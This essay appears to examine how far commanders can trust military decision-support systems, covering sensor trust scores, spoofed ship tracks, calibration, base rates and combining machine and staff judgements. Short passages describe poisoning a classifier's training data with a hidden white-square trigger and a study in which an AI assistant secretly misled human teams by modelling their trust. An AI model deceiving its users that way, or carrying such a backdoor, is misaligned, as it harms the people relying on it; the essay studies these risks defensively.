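- *Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (2019) combines forgetting with a "circuit-breaker". In its simulation, a processor behaved well for five tasks, reached a score of 0.82 and then began to send false feedback. Without the safeguards, its score dropped but was back at 0.80 after only four more tasks. With them, the circuit-breaker tripped at the sixth task and the score recovered slowly.

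All these schemes need someone to find out which reports were false. A buyer on eBay learns whether the goods arrived, but a headquarters may never learn whether a distant sensor saw a tank. A lie that nobody detects counts as a good report. Devices that an army borrows from a city have no record, so they all start at 0.5.

### A trial on simulated battlefield devices

Matei and Patriciu (2025), in *A Decision Tree Regression Algorithm for Real-Time Trust Evaluation*, tried using machine learning to score battlefield devices. In their design, soldiers' wearable sensors send readings to a nearby collection point, and drones relay them to a gateway computer. The gateway scores each device on five measures: the share of messages delivered, the share lost, the delay, the battery level and feedback from other devices or users. If the score is below a threshold, the gateway blocks the device or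 filters its traffic. It can do this even when it has lost contact with headquarters.

Matei and Patriciu tested the idea on simulated devices. They calculated each device's "true" score as a weighted sum of the five measures plus random noise. In the printed formula, longer delays raise the score, but this is probably a misprint, since the text describes the weight for delay as negative and longer delays went with lower scores in the data.

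They then trained a decision tree, a program that reaches an answer through a series of simple comparisons, to predict the scores. On newly simulated devices, the tuned tree explained about 84% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.836). Plain linear regression, which they had tried earlier, explained about 98%. They attribute the gap largely to the linear formula behind the data. The trial therefore tested how well a program could recover a formula they had chosen, not whether low scores identify compromised devices.

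The choice of measures is a bigger problem. A captured radio with a full battery and a strong signal could score well on four of the five measures while sending false positions. Only the fifth, feedback, might expose it, and in the simulated data battery level correlated with the score as strongly as feedback did.

Matei and Patriciu also propose a smaller penalty when a soldier's vital signs show stress, so that the gateway does not cut off a frightened or wounded soldier whose messages arrive late. This is sensible, but an enemy who could forge a racing heartbeat could exploit it. Matei and Patriciu leave protection against deliberate manipulation to future work.

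### Old records and false signals

Data can become false without any interference. In the earlier example, one flag raised the chance that the vehicle was hostile from 10% to 50%. If there is now an even chance that a different vehicle has taken its place, the figure should fall to 30%, halfway back to 10%. Tracking software normally makes this kind of adjustment, because its designers expect vehicles to move. A database of buildings may not, and an entry that was right ten years ago can look the same as one from yesterday.

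Spoofed data can also spread from one database to the next. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and tracking websites collect the broadcasts. In June 2021, AIS logs put the British destroyer HMS *Defender* within a few kilometres of a Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but a live webcam showed it docked in Odesa, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *UK Warship victim of Russian Cyberattack* (2021).

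That title blames Russia, but Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who found suspected false tracks for almost 100 vessels, told the BBC that researchers did not know who was responsible (*Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier*). Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, thought the military effect was limited because warships would never use AIS during tension or war.

Analysts who rely on the tracking websites are more exposed to false tracks. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* explains that the sites pass their data on to other providers and subscription services. An analyst who compares two services may find that they agree only because both have the same false track. The webcam was a better check because it did not depend on AIS.

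An attacker can also change an accurate reading after the sensor has sent it. James describes an experiment that altered data between the sensors and the software that used it, over a trusted network link and without breaking the rules of the connection. Proof of who sent a message was not enough to keep out bad data. In the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges, the operators' screens showed the machines running as ordered while they shook apart.

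### Misleading the classifier

An attacker can fool an image classifier by changing only its input. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) mentions a case in which a piece of black tape on a speed-limit sign caused a self-driving car's vision system to misread the sign. Someone with a copy of a classifier can calculate which small changes to the pixels will push it towards a chosen label, and a person looking at the picture may not notice them.

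An enemy usually cannot edit the pictures inside a drone, so it is more practical to change how the target looks. In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers with car tyres on their wings. A senior technologist at US Central Command later confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare a target with a stored image, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. This is not evidence that any missile missed because of the tyres.

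Data poisoning, or tampering with the training data, corrupts a system before it reaches the field. An attacker might add pictures of tanks with a white square on the turret and label them as lorries. The finished classifier could then recognise ordinary tanks perfectly and pass every test, because the developers would have no reason to test it on tanks with white squares. If a whole army uses the same classifier, ten drones could all classify such a tank as a lorry. Robust averaging would not help, because all ten reports would contain the same error even though no sensor had been compromised.

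### What the final display leaves out

Much of the information needed to catch these errors is available when a device sends its reading. In Matei and Patriciu's design, each message carries the device's identity, the time, the sensor it came from and optional quality warnings. Later steps can drop these details as fusion software merges several readings into one position, a program turns a probability into a category, and the map shows a red symbol.

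A fixed threshold makes this worse. If the map marks every vehicle with an estimated probability above 50% as hostile, one at 51% looks the same as one at 99%. Another program may then treat the "hostile" label as certain and rank targets without accounting for the original doubt.

A displayed percentage can also mislead if it covers only part of the question. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a vehicle is a tank, a 90% chance that it is still there and a 90% chance that no civilians are nearby. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 73%. If the screen shows only the classifier's 90%, someone has to remember the other two uncertainties.

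Sometimes the missing information is in another system. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that before the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, an analyst's 2019 note about changes at the site was stored in a tool with no link to the official target database.

Adding an explanation to the screen may not help. *When AI Persuades* (2026) tested more than 200 people and found that their trust did not fall substantially when wrong outputs came with misleading explanations. Staff can check the underlying data if the display lets them open the original image, see when it was taken and trace which reports share a source. But a cell handling hundreds of targets a day may not have time for these checks.

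### Attacks on trust itself

An enemy who wants a commander to follow false advice needs the commander to keep trusting the system. In *Learning to Lie*, teams of three people answered trivia questions with an AI assistant that secretly worked against them. The assistant used a model of how the players' trust changed to decide how to influence the group, and it harmed the teams' performance.

A different enemy may want to provoke algorithm aversion, so commanders stop using a system that works. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) point out in *Position* that this aim conflicts with deceiving users, because false outputs cannot affect people's decisions once they ignore the system. In their simulations, attacking more often was not always more effective. An attacker who wants to deceive users does better to wait until a run of correct answers has made them relax their checks, while one who wants to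 drive them away needs errors they will notice.

Lu and colleagues tested which errors do the most damage. They asked 225 online workers to identify birds in 26 photographs with the help of a classifier that was 96% accurate. Participants guessed, saw the classifier's answer and then made a final choice. The researchers tampered with five of the first 16 photographs so that the classifier got them wrong. For some participants they chose the five at random, and for others they chose birds that people could identify confidently on their own. They left the last ten photographs alone, and the classifier got them all right.

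On those last ten, participants who had seen the classifier fail on easy birds agreed with it less often than those who had seen it fail on random ones. The effect was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation between participants. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched to the classifier's answer after disagreeing with it. The experiment had no group without tampering, so it cannot show how much the attacks reduced reliance overall.

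If the result carries over to soldiers, a crude decoy could help an enemy even when it fools nobody on the staff. Staff who see the software mistake an obvious dummy for a tank might then ignore the software when it finds a real tank.

Fake data can also reduce trust in a whole network. Bergman (2021) warned that the false ship tracks could reduce confidence in AIS, which crews use to avoid collisions. The tracks appeared on a website and did not affect the broadcasts between nearby ships, so a captain who stopped relying on those broadcasts because of the tracks would have given up a working safety system.

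## Error rates, base rates and stated confidence

Staff who have watched software mistake a dummy for a tank know about one error. To decide how much weight to give its next recommendation, they also need to know how often it errs, in which direction, and whether anyone has measured this in similar conditions.

### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

A system that looks for hostile vehicles can miss a hostile one or flag a harmless one. Its hit rate is the share of hostile vehicles that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless vehicles that it flags. Either rate means little without the other, because a system that flags every vehicle has a perfect hit rate.

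To work out what share of alarms are right, a commander needs the base rate as well as the hit rate and the false-positive rate. The base rate is how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 vehicles in a district are hostile. A system with a hit rate of 90% flags 18 of them. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The staff receive 67 alarms, and about 27% of them are right.

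A supplier could call this system "90% accurate", meaning its hit rate, or "95% accurate", because it classifies 949 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. A program that never flagged anything would score 98% on the second measure but miss every hostile vehicle.

Engineers often use two other measures, precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (another name for the hit rate). The F1 score combines them:

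F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This measure runs from 0 to 1, and here it is 0.41. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) suggests it for judging how well a system spots anomalies. But it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which a commander choosing targets would rarely do.

The next table applies the same system to districts with different base rates.

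| Hostile vehicles per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2 | 50 | 3% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

A test on 500 tanks and 500 lorries would produce the bottom row, and a search of a quiet district would produce the top one. The base rate can also fall during a campaign. If the force destroys 15 of the 20 hostile vehicles, the next search will correctly flag four or five vehicles and still raise 49 false alarms, so only about 8% of the alarms will be right. Staff who came to trust the software in the first week will then trust it too much, even though the software has not changed.

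In war the staff can usually only estimate the base rate. If they think the district holds between 10 and 40 hostile vehicles, they should tell the commander that between 15% and 43% of the alarms are right.

The same system is much better at ruling vehicles out. Of the 933 vehicles it does not flag, only two are hostile. This could help an officer choose a quiet road for a convoy. But treating the 67 alarms as a target list would mostly mean attacking harmless vehicles.

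Most classifiers score each object and flag those that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold might cut the false-positive rate to 1% and the hit rate to 70%. The staff would then get 14 true alarms and about 10 false ones, but the system would miss six hostile vehicles instead of two. The better setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A unit that wants warning of an attack may accept many false alarms, but one choosing what to bomb should not.

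### When to believe a stated confidence

To check a system's stated confidence, the staff can collect all the outputs marked 80% and count how many proved right. If there are 200 such outputs, about 160 should be correct. If only 120 are, the system is overconfident, and the staff should read its "80%" as 60%. They can repeat the count for outputs marked 60%, 70% and so on. When the stated confidence matches the share of correct outputs at every level, engineers call the system well calibrated, a term that here refers to the system's numbers rather than the user's trust.

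The count needs a fair number of cases, because even a well-calibrated system would get six or fewer out of ten labels marked 80% right about one time in eight. The method also works for grades such as "high confidence", as long as someone records the grades and later finds out what was true.

The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, sums up a forecasting record in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

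Suppose a system gives three vehicles an 80%, 80% and 10% chance of being hostile, and only the first one is. If hostile counts as 1 and not hostile as 0, the squared differences between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.64 and 0.01, which average 0.23. Most of that comes from the second vehicle, because squaring penalises a confident mistake heavily.

The score is also best, meaning lowest, when a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system gives ten labels the same confidence and eight of them prove right, it scores 0.16 for stating 80%, but 0.20 for stating either 60% or 100%.

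A useless system can still get a low Brier score. In the district with 20 hostile vehicles, a program that gave every vehicle a 2% chance of being hostile would be perfectly calibrated and would score about 0.02, but it would not help distinguish hostile vehicles from the others. A fair test therefore compares a system's score with that of a program that only repeats the base rate.

A change in the base rate can also miscalibrate a classifier. Suppose developers calibrated one on pictures in which half the vehicles were hostile. When it shows an 80% probability that a vehicle is hostile, the picture is four times as likely to come from a hostile vehicle as from a harmless one. In a district where only 2% of vehicles are hostile, the same picture implies a probability of about 7.5%. Software can make this correction if someone supplies the new base rate, but otherwise the screen will still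 show 80%.

### Test results from another place or season

Hit rates and false-positive rates can change too. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) give the example of a program that finds flooded buildings in aerial photographs. If it learned from pictures of Houston, it might do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. They also point to models of shopping, traffic and supply chains that worked well until people changed their habits in the 2020 pandemic.

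Armed forces publish few measurements of this kind. In tests reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Its training data was weighted towards deserts, and its success rate dropped in other terrain. The software has changed since, so these figures may be out of date. They also don't include a false-positive rate, so readers can't work out how many of its alarms were right.

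In Ukraine, Maven's algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. Of more than 1,500 algorithms, only about two dozen were chosen for use there. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and an army that enters a new theatre in winter may not have that many of the enemy's vehicles under snow.

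The share of alarms that are right can fall more than a commander would expect from the change in either rate. If snow cut the hit rate in the earlier example to 60% and doubled the false-positive rate to 10%, the system would find 12 of the 20 hostile vehicles and wrongly flag 98 others. About 11% of its alarms would be right, down from 27%.

Enemies also adapt deliberately. Crews whose vehicles survive will repeat whatever they think hid them, so a hit rate measured in the first month of a war is likely to overstate the hit rate in the sixth.

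A unit can run its own test on local images, but a small test proves little. A system that mislabels 6% of vehicles would still get 50 in a row right about one time in 20. Daily use gives more data, though mostly about false alarms. Staff who investigate all 67 alarms will find the 49 false ones. The two missed vehicles are among the 933 that staff had no reason to examine, and a random check of 100 of those would find neither about four times in five. A unit that learns only from its alarms can therefore conclude that its system misses nothing.

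### Language models

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and replies to requests in text. Companies including Palantir and Scale AI have advertised military systems built on these models. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations of something like an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, generates plans and sends commands to uncrewed vehicles. Each of those tasks has its own error rate, so a good record in one is weak evidence about the others. The conversational style may also encourage users to give the system tasks on which nobody has tested it.

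While a classifier's mistake is one wrong label, a language model's may be one wrong sentence in a page of correct ones, written just as fluently as the rest. If a summary contains 20 statements and each has an independent 97% chance of being right, there is a 54% chance that they are all right. Asking the model to justify a statement may not help, since CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications. The model also generates phrases such as "highly likely" as part of its text, and staff should not treat them as probabilities until they have checked many of them against the facts.

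Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they guess when they do not know the answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives no penalty for declining to answer. The company calls its measure of guessing the "hallucination rate", and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as:

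wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
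| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% in the last row is the share of wrong answers among only the questions it did not answer correctly, so its share of wrong answers among all questions is much smaller. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answered 58% of the questions correctly. Its 11% applies to the other 42%, which makes about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions.

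Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% correct and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. When it gave a full answer, that answer was right about 87% of the time, compared with about 93% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which declined to answer more often. A staff that can check every answer might prefer Claude Fable 5.2 because it gives more correct answers, but a staff that cannot might be better off with Gemini 4 Carbon.

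The rate can also change between versions or settings. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 11% at its high effort setting, which allows more computation per answer, and 4% at medium. An armed force that updates its model or changes a setting should measure the errors again. The test covers fields such as law, health and software but has no military category, so it is more useful for comparing models than for predicting how many errors an intelligence summary will contain.

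### Judging a plan by "fit"

A staff can't score a plan of attack this way, because there is no known correct plan to compare it with. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that, apart from models based on physics, few models of tactics or operations have been adequately validated. A staff can still score the forecasts inside a plan, such as an 80% chance that the enemy's reserves will need six hours to arrive.

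In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) accepts reliability as a test for classifiers but argues that commanders need another standard for plans, because the best available plan can fail and one based on a coincidence in the data can succeed. He borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer (such as classifying a vehicle), and mysteries, which do not (such as what the enemy intends).

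He also cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. This is plausible, but a less reliable system is safer only if its users are much more vigilant. Suppose one system makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and its users catch none of them. If another makes 100 errors in the same number of cases, its users must catch more than 90 for it to be safer.

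Pfaff's alternative is to judge how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits the environment in which it has to work. He divides fit into three parts:

- Representational fit is how accurately and clearly the system presents what matters, including its own uncertainty.
- Inferential fit is how plausible and coherent the explanations are that people and software produce together.
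- Adaptive fit is how well those explanations lead to timely decisions, and how well the results correct the next round.

In Pfaff's main example, software flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley because they are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. The staff suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable such as air defences. They then have the software look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support one explanation or the other, and the assessment changes as evidence arrives. A reliability score for the first alert would not measure most of what made this process useful.

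The proposal's questions are sensible, but they are hard to turn into a decision about whether to trust a particular plan. Several of its measures, such as the accuracy of the picture and the F1 score, are themselves measures of reliability. The others have no agreed scale, and Pfaff sets no level at which fit becomes good enough to act on. He also writes that a commander learns whether an explanation was good enough only after acting, by seeing whether the action achieved its goal. That brings back the problem of luck, since by his own argument a bad plan can succeed. Averaging over many decisions would reduce the role of luck, but a commander may plan only one major river crossing in a war.

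Pfaff compares trust in such a system to the trust that animals place in their senses, and notes that a predator can survive without catching all its prey. A failed chase wastes a predator's energy, but a mistaken strike can kill civilians, so the fact that a force survives its mistake does not show that its system was good enough.

One measure Pfaff adopts could give bad advice a high score. "Cognitive resonance", a term he takes from Attila Márton Putnoki and Tamás Orosz, is how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some agreement is useful, because a plan should serve the commander's aims. But software that always proposed what the commander expected would score close to 1, even when the commander was wrong. Pfaff warns that judging machine advice by human experience can reinforce people's biases. A staff using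 this measure would need to separate agreement about the goal, which the commander is entitled to set, from agreement about facts such as where the enemy is.

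## Weighing a recommendation against the staff's judgement

Commanders often get two answers to the same question, one from a decision-support system and one from the staff. If it is a yes-or-no question and someone has measured how often each source is right, the commander can use simple arithmetic to work out how far to trust the answers.

### When the machine and the staff agree or disagree

Suppose a vehicle is as likely to be hostile as harmless before anyone examines it. The machine identifies such vehicles correctly 90% of the time and the staff 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 vehicles, the results would look like this:

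| | Staff right | Staff wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 675 | 225 |
| Machine wrong | 75 | 25 |

The machine and the staff give the same answer for 700 vehicles, and that answer is right for 675 of them, or about 96%. They disagree about the other 300. The machine is right about 225 of those, so in a disagreement it has a 75% chance of being right.

Working in odds gives the same results faster, as it does with sensors. If the machine and the staff agree, multiplying the machine's 9 to 1 by the staff's 3 to 1 gives 27 to 1, and if they disagree, dividing gives 3 to 1 in the machine's favour. The result also depends on the base rate. Where only one vehicle in 50 is hostile, a "hostile" label from both would be right about 36% of the time.

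It also changes with the machine's reliability. If snow cuts that to 70%, the machine's chance of being right in a disagreement falls to 44%, and the commander should prefer the staff. With even starting odds, the source that is more reliable in the current conditions is always more likely to be right in a disagreement.

With the original figures, a commander who always picks the likelier answer will pick the machine's every time and be right 90% of the time, the same as if there were no staff. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a proof that a rule based only on each side's overall accuracy generally cannot beat the better side. The staff's answer matters when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, or when the staff know something about the particular case.

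### What a mistake would cost

A commander can wrongly strike a harmless vehicle or wrongly hold back from a hostile one. If *p* is the probability that the vehicle is hostile, the expected cost of striking is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a wrongful strike. The expected cost of holding back is *p* times the cost of a missed target. Striking is the better choice when *p* is greater than:

cost of wrongly acting / (cost of wrongly acting + cost of wrongly holding back)

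If a wrongful strike is nine times worse than a missed target, the threshold is 90%. When both the machine and the staff identify a vehicle as hostile, the probability that it is hostile is 96%, which is above the threshold. When only the machine does, the probability is 75%. The vehicle is still probably hostile, but the commander should look for more information or hold fire because the probability is below the threshold.

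The next table applies five rules to 2,000 vehicles, half of them hostile. It counts each missed target as 1 and each wrongful strike as 9.

| Rule | Harmless vehicles struck | Hostile vehicles missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never strike | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Follow the machine | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Follow the staff | 250 | 250 | 2,500 |
| Strike only if both identify the vehicle as hostile | 25 | 325 | 550 |
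| Strike if either does | 325 | 25 | 2,950 |

Following the machine alone does no better than never firing, because its 90% accuracy only just reaches the threshold for firing. Requiring the staff to agree as well nearly halves the harm from wrong decisions, even though the staff are wrong more than twice as often as the machine.

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, give the example of a treatment whose benefit to the sick is nine times its harm to the healthy. Doctors should give it if the chance of disease is above 10%. A commander warned of a missile attack on a barracks faces a similar choice. If staying during an attack would be nine times worse than leaving when none comes, the soldiers should leave even when the staff expect an attack and the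 machine does not, since the chance of an attack is still 25%.

People may not follow the formula even when they know it. Djulbegovic and colleagues asked 41 people, nearly all of them practising physicians, about imaginary patients. As the formula predicts, fewer chose to treat when the benefits were smaller relative to the harms. But even though the researchers had told participants the calculated threshold, a model that also included regret and gut reactions matched their choices better.

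Whether a wrongful strike is nine times worse than a missed target is a moral and military judgement that nobody can settle by measurement. The threshold depends heavily on this ratio. It is 75% if a wrongful strike is judged 3 times worse, and 99% if it is judged 99 times worse.

The law sets no numerical threshold for how certain a commander must be before attacking. Under a 2023 revision of the US Defense Department's law-of-war manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Some doubt does not rule out an attack. The law professor Michael Schmitt argues in the Lieber Institute's *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023) that no single level of certainty suits every case. In his view, a reasonable attacker may accept more doubt when the target is more valuable, and less when a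 mistake would harm more civilians.

Schmitt would also discount a target's value for the chance that the attack fails, or that it succeeds and achieves nothing. If a weapon has a 60% chance of destroying the vehicle, the loss from sparing a hostile vehicle is 0.6 instead of 1, and the threshold in the example rises to about 94%. Even when the sum favours a strike, the law still requires the commander to take feasible precautions to verify the target and to judge separately whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

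Sometimes a commander can make a mistake less harmful. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull imagines a weapon that recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Its operators could use it only at night, when the buses are empty, keep it 500 feet away from schools and choose a smaller munition. The weapon would then encounter fewer buses and its mistakes would kill fewer people, even though its software would be no better at telling a bus from an armoured vehicle. If similar measures made a wrongful strike three times as bad as a missed target, instead of nine times, the threshold would fall to 75%.

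A second look can also help resolve the disagreement. Suppose the machine classifies the vehicle as hostile, the staff disagree, and a patrol that is right 90% of the time checks it independently. If the patrol reports that the vehicle is hostile, the probability that it is hostile rises from 75% to 96%. If the patrol reports that it is not, the probability falls to 25%. The vehicle may drive off in the meantime, but the commander was not going to strike at 75% anyway, so the main drawback of waiting is the danger to the patrol.

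### When the staff are not an independent check

The 96% figure is correct only if the staff reached their answer without the machine's help. Suppose busy analysts copy the machine's answer half the time. When the staff and the machine agree, they are then right only about 93% of the time. The staff's record improves from 75% to 82.5%, because it now includes many of the machine's correct answers. A commander who used the improved record and still assumed independence would calculate 98%, and so would put more trust in the staff's agreement when it had become a weaker check on the machine.

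Analysts who never see the machine's answer can still repeat its mistakes if they study the same picture. In an extreme case, the staff misidentify every vehicle that the machine misidentifies. Out of 1,000 vehicles, both might identify 750 correctly and 100 wrongly, and disagree about the other 150. They would be right 88% of the time when they agree, compared with 90% for the machine overall, because the machine is right about all the vehicles they disagree on.

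*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the resulting error can be when people are looking for something rare. In its example, one person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent flags mean an 83.1% chance. A doctor who still believes the 83.1% figure when both flags rest on the same X-ray makes a mistake that Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect.

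In this mathematical model, overlap is the share of the AI system's evidence that the person already has. If a person neglects some overlap, they can do worse with a weak system's advice than without it. When overlap is heavy, having the system advise the person is never the best arrangement. The person should decide alone while the system is weak, and the system should decide alone once it is strong. Improving the system does not reduce the overlap if it still draws on the same sources. These results come from a model, not a trial, but they suggest that a headquarters gains more from a scout or a new sensor than from a second analyst at the same screen.

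Software can also weaken the checks within a staff. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, those crews made more errors than crews with paper checklists, and they talked to each other less before deciding. If three officers each accept the software's output without discussing it, their agreement should count as only one opinion.

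The simplest protection is for the staff to write down their answer, and what they based it on, before they see the machine's.

### How accurate the staff are

Armed forces seldom measure how accurate their officers' judgements are, though they test their software at least occasionally. The best evidence on officers' accuracy comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which analyses more than 60,000 estimates by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials, most of them students at defence colleges, judged how likely it was that statements about world affairs were true. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 57% of the time.

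They were also more inclined to believe false statements than to doubt true ones. Statements they gave a 10% chance of being true were true 32% of the time, a smaller error than they made at 90%. A staff with the same habit would see too many threats, so a commander would have reason to give less weight to its "hostile" labels than to its "harmless" ones. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

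Suppose an officer is "90% sure" that a machine is wrong, but the machine has been right 90% of the time. If we take both figures at face value, the machine is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the officer is right only 57% of the time when claiming to be 90% sure, the machine has about an 87% chance of being right.

The study measured quick answers to survey questions, and a staff working on a real target would take more care. Careful professionals can even be underconfident. The same article cites an examination that found this in 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government intelligence unit. A commander therefore cannot reduce every staff's stated confidence by the same amount and has to keep a record of how their own staff's confidence compares with its results.

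Some methods weight each answer by its confidence instead of by the overall record of the person or machine that gave it. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) found that this did at least as well as a weighted average of the answers. It works only if people and machines are right more often when they are more confident, and tend to make different mistakes. A staff that is right 57% of the time when it claims 90% confidence can still contribute if it is right less often when it claims 60%, because the software can correct a consistent exaggeration.

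### What the staff may know

The staff's 75% is an average over easy and hard cases, and may include a few in which an officer has decisive information that the machine lacks. Campagner and colleagues call these "broken leg" cases, after an example by the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may predict very reliably that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has broken his leg should ignore it.

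In a headquarters, the essential fact that a machine lacks is often a recent change. A liaison officer may have heard an hour ago that an allied unit is using captured vehicles, or that a clinic has moved into an empty barracks. The missing fact may also be context, such as a funeral that explains why forty armed men have gathered, or a local truce that nobody has entered in a database. Suppose staff with first-hand news of this kind are right 95% of the time, and the machine is right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the staff would have a 68% chance of being right, and probably more, because the machine is likely to be less accurate when it lacks an essential fact.

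The staff also know what the commander is trying to achieve. Even with accurate facts, a program may rank a bridge as the best target because destroying it would delay the enemy most, while the staff know that their own force will need to cross it. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* cites the US "body count" in Vietnam as a warning about judging a war by what is easy to count, and lists moral, human and contextual factors among the things AI tends to leave out.

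Staff may feel that "something is off" without having found a broken leg. In the original example, staff who disagree with the machine are wrong three times out of four. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people can correct an AI system in relatively few cases, and describes the difficulty as one of precision, because people have to pick out those cases without overruling the system in many others.

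Campagner and colleagues turn this into a test that a headquarters could apply to its own records, provided it later learns which answers were right. If the commander always accepts an answer on which the machine and the staff agree, the combined decisions will be more accurate than either source alone only if two conditions are met. The staff must be right in more than half of the disagreements where the commander sides with them, and the machine must be right in more than half of those where the commander sides with it.

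### Whether commanders should defer

A good deal of evidence supports the view that a commander should defer to a system that has proved better than the staff. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, cite an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They also argue that when people and machines share too many errors, no way of combining their answers and confidence can beat the better one. Their formula for this threshold is exact only when both are barely better than guessing, so it can't be relied on for a machine that is right 90% of the time.

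Campagner and colleagues examined seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how often the clinicians were right when they disagreed with the system and kept their own answer.

| Diagnosis | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Right when overruling the AI |
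|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

In the first four studies, the AI system's advice made clinicians more accurate, but the system alone was more accurate still. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong system discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest almost the opposite problem. With the knee scans, clinicians would have done better to defer more, since they kept a wrong answer against correct advice 238 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 21 times.

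In the last three studies, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the system, and the two together were more accurate than either alone. Five of the seven systems were simulated, and nobody was trying to deceive any of the seven. The results support deference only on similar tasks, where answers can be checked and the system's accuracy has been measured in the same conditions. A system that was 90% accurate in another season may be only 70% accurate in the current one, and a commander would be wrong to defer to it at that level.

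Other writers hold that judgement must stay with the commander even if the machine is often better. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, base their case on what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. Commanders develop it by making decisions. If they spend years approving a machine's choices, they may lack it when the machine fails or the enemy does something new. The argument is plausible, but it rests more on theory than on measurements of officers. It supports having commanders practise without the machine more strongly than it supports overruling a better answer when lives depend on it.

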